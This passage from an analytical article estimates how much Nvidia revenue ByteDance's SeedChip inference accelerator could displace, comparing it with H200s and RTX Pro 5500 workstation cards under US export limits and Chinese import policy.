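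This is a generous assumption. Without a US licence, ByteDance could get close to the H20's processing performance only if an approved designer vouched for the chip. Matching the H20's bandwidth would also require HBM, and Reuters' source referred only to memory chips, without specifying HBM. If SeedChip instead had the same bandwidth as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, 1.6 TB/s, it would have a third of the H200's.

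Suppose for now that Nvidia chips would otherwise have done all of SeedChip's work:

| SeedChips made | H200s replaced, by processing performance | H200s replaced, by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 83,000 |
| 350,000 | 52,000 | 292,000 |

The estimate of how much Nvidia revenue the plan could replace depends more on the choice of measure than on whether the total is 100,000 or 350,000 chips. Either measure can be right for inference, because what limits a chip's output changes as it serves more users at once.

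For the 70-billion-parameter model considered earlier, both chips spend most of their time reading parameters from memory when handling up to about 37 simultaneous requests, and an H20-class chip produces 83% as many tokens as an H200. At 100 requests, the H20-class chip has reached its processing limit of about 2,100 tokens per second, which is 31% of the H200's output of about 6,900. From about 206 requests, the H200 is also at its processing limit, about 14,100 tokens per second, and the ratio stays at 15%.

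Doubao would probably fall between the two extremes. ByteDance has enough users to group many requests, which favours the H200, but each user waits longer as the groups get larger. Long prompts also favour the H200, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt at once. Long conversations favour SeedChip, because the chip has to keep reading the data it has stored about each one, which makes memory bandwidth more important.

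The share of SeedChip's work that Nvidia chips would otherwise do is the hardest part to estimate. Nvidia's share of accelerator shipments in China, 34% in the first half of 2026, is a rough substitute. On that basis, 100,000 SeedChips would replace about 5,000 H200s by processing performance or 28,000 by bandwidth. The true share for ByteDance could be higher, since it bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025. It could also be much lower, because SeedChip is for inference, which Chinese officials wanted companies to run on domestic chips.

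### What those chips are worth

An H200 cost about $34,000 in China in late 2025, including its share of an eight-chip server. Nvidia would have received less, because part of that price paid for the rest of the server. Prices on the unofficial market later tripled, but the extra money went to sellers there, not to Nvidia.

The table is again based on the assumption that Nvidia chips would otherwise have done all the work. It compares the results with Nvidia's expected revenue of $423.6 billion for the year to January 2027 and its Chinese revenue of $19.7 billion in the previous year. The $423.6 billion is the sum of three reported quarters and Nvidia's forecast for the fourth.

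| SeedChips and measure | Value of H200s replaced | Share of Nvidia's total revenue | Compared with Chinese revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, processing performance | $0.5 billion | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100,000, memory bandwidth | $2.8 billion | 0.7% | 14% |
| 350,000, processing performance | $1.8 billion | 0.4% | 9% |
| 350,000, memory bandwidth | $9.9 billion | 2.3% | 50% |

If Nvidia chips would have done only 34% of the work, the range for 100,000 SeedChips falls to between $0.2 billion and $1.0 billion.

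These amounts are small for Nvidia as a whole. Its revenue grew by $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters of 2026, about seven times the larger estimate for ByteDance's first year of production, 100,000 SeedChips. The US government's H20 restriction cost Nvidia $10.5 billion of sales in two quarters, nearly four times that estimate.

If the larger estimates are right, SeedChip could be a problem for Nvidia's business in China, even though the effect on the whole company would be hard to see. The $2.8 billion is close to everything Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the first three quarters of its financial year, which was less than $3.3 billion. It is also about a fifth of the $14 billion that ByteDance had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026.

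### Sales that Nvidia could not have made

The dollar figures so far assume that ByteDance could have bought as many H200s from Nvidia as it wanted. But the US reportedly licensed up to 100,000 per company, and ByteDance had received only about 10,000 by August.

Such limits protect Nvidia's sales from SeedChip. If ByteDance wants more H200s than it can get, it can run some of its work on SeedChips and still buy every H200 the two governments allow. Nvidia loses sales only if SeedChips reduce ByteDance's demand for H200s below the limit.

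Suppose ByteDance wanted 133,000 H200s, an equal share of the orders that Beijing reportedly allowed three companies to place in January. The results would be:

| H200s' worth of work done by SeedChips | H200s ByteDance still wants | Nvidia's loss if the limit is 100,000 | Nvidia's loss if the limit is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 118,000 | None | None |
| 52,000 | 81,000 | 19,000 chips, $0.6 billion | None |
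| 83,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 chips, $1.7 billion | None |
| 292,000 | None | 100,000 chips, $3.4 billion | 10,000 chips, $0.3 billion |

The $9.9 billion loss falls to at most $3.4 billion because ByteDance could not have bought more than 100,000 H200s under the US limit. At the summer's low delivery levels, 100,000 SeedChips would not have reduced Nvidia's revenue on either measure. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips in November, so there have been no new H200 sales since then for SeedChip to replace.

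Nvidia might also have sold the chips to somebody else. Kress said in August that Nvidia expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the year to January 2028. Its customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth, she said, but Nvidia could not make enough chips to match them. Older chips were in demand too, and she said in May that the price of renting an H100 had risen by 20% since the start of the year. If ByteDance declined an H200, Nvidia could sell it to a cloud company in another country. By contrast, Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had to write off much of its H20 stock when that market closed.

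This protection depends on the shortage of AI chips. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would have more trouble replacing a lost Chinese customer.

### If ByteDance's chip is a year late

A one-year delay would move the entire loss from 2026 to 2027. If Nvidia's revenue grows by 70%, to about $720 billion, the estimated $2.8 billion loss from 100,000 chips would then be 0.4% of revenue instead of 0.7%.

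A late SeedChip would also face stronger Chinese competition. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as an H20 and more than three times the processing performance. If ByteDance could buy enough 950DTs in 2027, SeedChip would be more likely to replace Huawei's chips than Nvidia's.

In the meantime, ByteDance would need other chips. The delay could benefit Nvidia if it had chips to sell ByteDance, and otherwise would benefit Huawei, Cambricon or Iluvatar.

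A ByteDance accelerator reportedly fell short of expectations in 2026, and its successor is unlikely to arrive in large numbers before 2028. If that chip was SeedChip, it probably took almost no revenue from Nvidia in 2026.

### Three million workstation cards

ByteDance wanted Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards as well as the H200. On 20 October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million of the cards. Two sources said the cards cost about $11,400 each, which gives the orders a combined sticker price of more than $35 billion. That is over ten times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the first three quarters of its financial year.

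The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia introduced in September, is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, has 84 GB of memory and draws 600 watts, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). The memory is GDDR7, a type made for graphics cards, so Nvidia does not need scarce HBM to build the card.

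GDDR7 is also slower. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) gives the card's memory bandwidth as 1.4 TB/s, about 29% of the H200's. The 70-billion-parameter model would just fit on one card, but reading its parameters would take 50 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.6 on an H200. A single user would therefore get at most 20 tokens a second. That is still faster than most people read, so the card could run a chatbot, but it would be poor for training a large model.

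The card also costs about 15% more per unit of memory bandwidth than an H200 did in late 2025, even though the H200's price included a share of the server. The companies probably ordered it because they could not get enough of anything better.

### Whether the cards can reach China

Reuters described the card as export-compliant and one of the most powerful Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers. US rules are more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. If Nvidia relies on this provision, the card's TPP is less than about 30% of the H200's.

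The provision depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, not on where a customer installs it. But with orders this large from three internet companies, most of the cards would almost certainly end up in data centres. The US could decide that this defeats the purpose of its controls, as it did with the H20. According to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), Nvidia used the news to criticise the curbs as "outdated".

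It is unclear whether Beijing will admit the cards in large numbers. The orders do not guarantee this, because Chinese officials had also let the same three companies order H200s and then kept most of them out. Officials arguably have more reason to keep out the RTX Pro 5500, because it is best suited to inference, the market they wanted to keep for domestic suppliers.

Nvidia also cannot make nearly enough of them. It told customers it could not guarantee to fill their orders, and one of Reuters' sources said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million cards for the whole world in 2027, while Chinese orders had passed six million.

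By 4 November, the Chinese orders had reached about $70 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which cited Bloomberg. Nvidia was due to deliver tens of thousands of cards, roughly 1% of the orders, over the following few months, so deliveries at scale had not yet begun. That 1% would be about $0.7 billion, less than a third of Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter that had just ended.

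The orders probably exaggerate what the companies need. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. Three million cards would be three-quarters of the AI accelerators that IDC counted in China in 2025, and they would draw 1.8 gigawatts of power, excluding the rest of the servers. The $70 billion is also more than Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market for a year.

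### What the card changes

If Nvidia could sell only the H200 in China, it would have had almost no revenue there for SeedChip to replace by the end of 2026. The RTX Pro 5500 again gives Nvidia sales that SeedChip could replace, because it would do the same work as SeedChip and apparently doesn't need the kind of US licence that delayed the H200.

An H20-class SeedChip has as much memory bandwidth as 2.9 of the cards. By that measure, 100,000 SeedChips could replace about 286,000 cards worth $3.3 billion, slightly more than the equivalent estimate for the H200.

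Nvidia would probably not lose that money in 2027, however. If ByteDance cancelled 286,000 cards, more than 5.7 million would remain on order in China, nearly twice what Nvidia can make for the whole world. Even if true demand were half the orders, Nvidia could probably sell the cancelled cards to Alibaba, Tencent or a customer in another country. SeedChip would reduce Nvidia's sales only once Nvidia's production had caught up with real demand, or if Beijing blocked the cards and left Nvidia with nothing to sell.

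In November, Nvidia again assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) shows. But since May, it has reported workstation products under a separate heading, Edge Computing, along with PCs, games consoles and cars. If Nvidia counts the RTX Pro 5500 there, it could sell ByteDance billions of dollars' worth of the cards while its Chinese data-centre revenue stayed at zero. Edge Computing brought in about $8.2 billion in the October quarter, based on Nvidia's published total and data-centre figures, so even a tenth of the $35 billion order would add noticeably to it.
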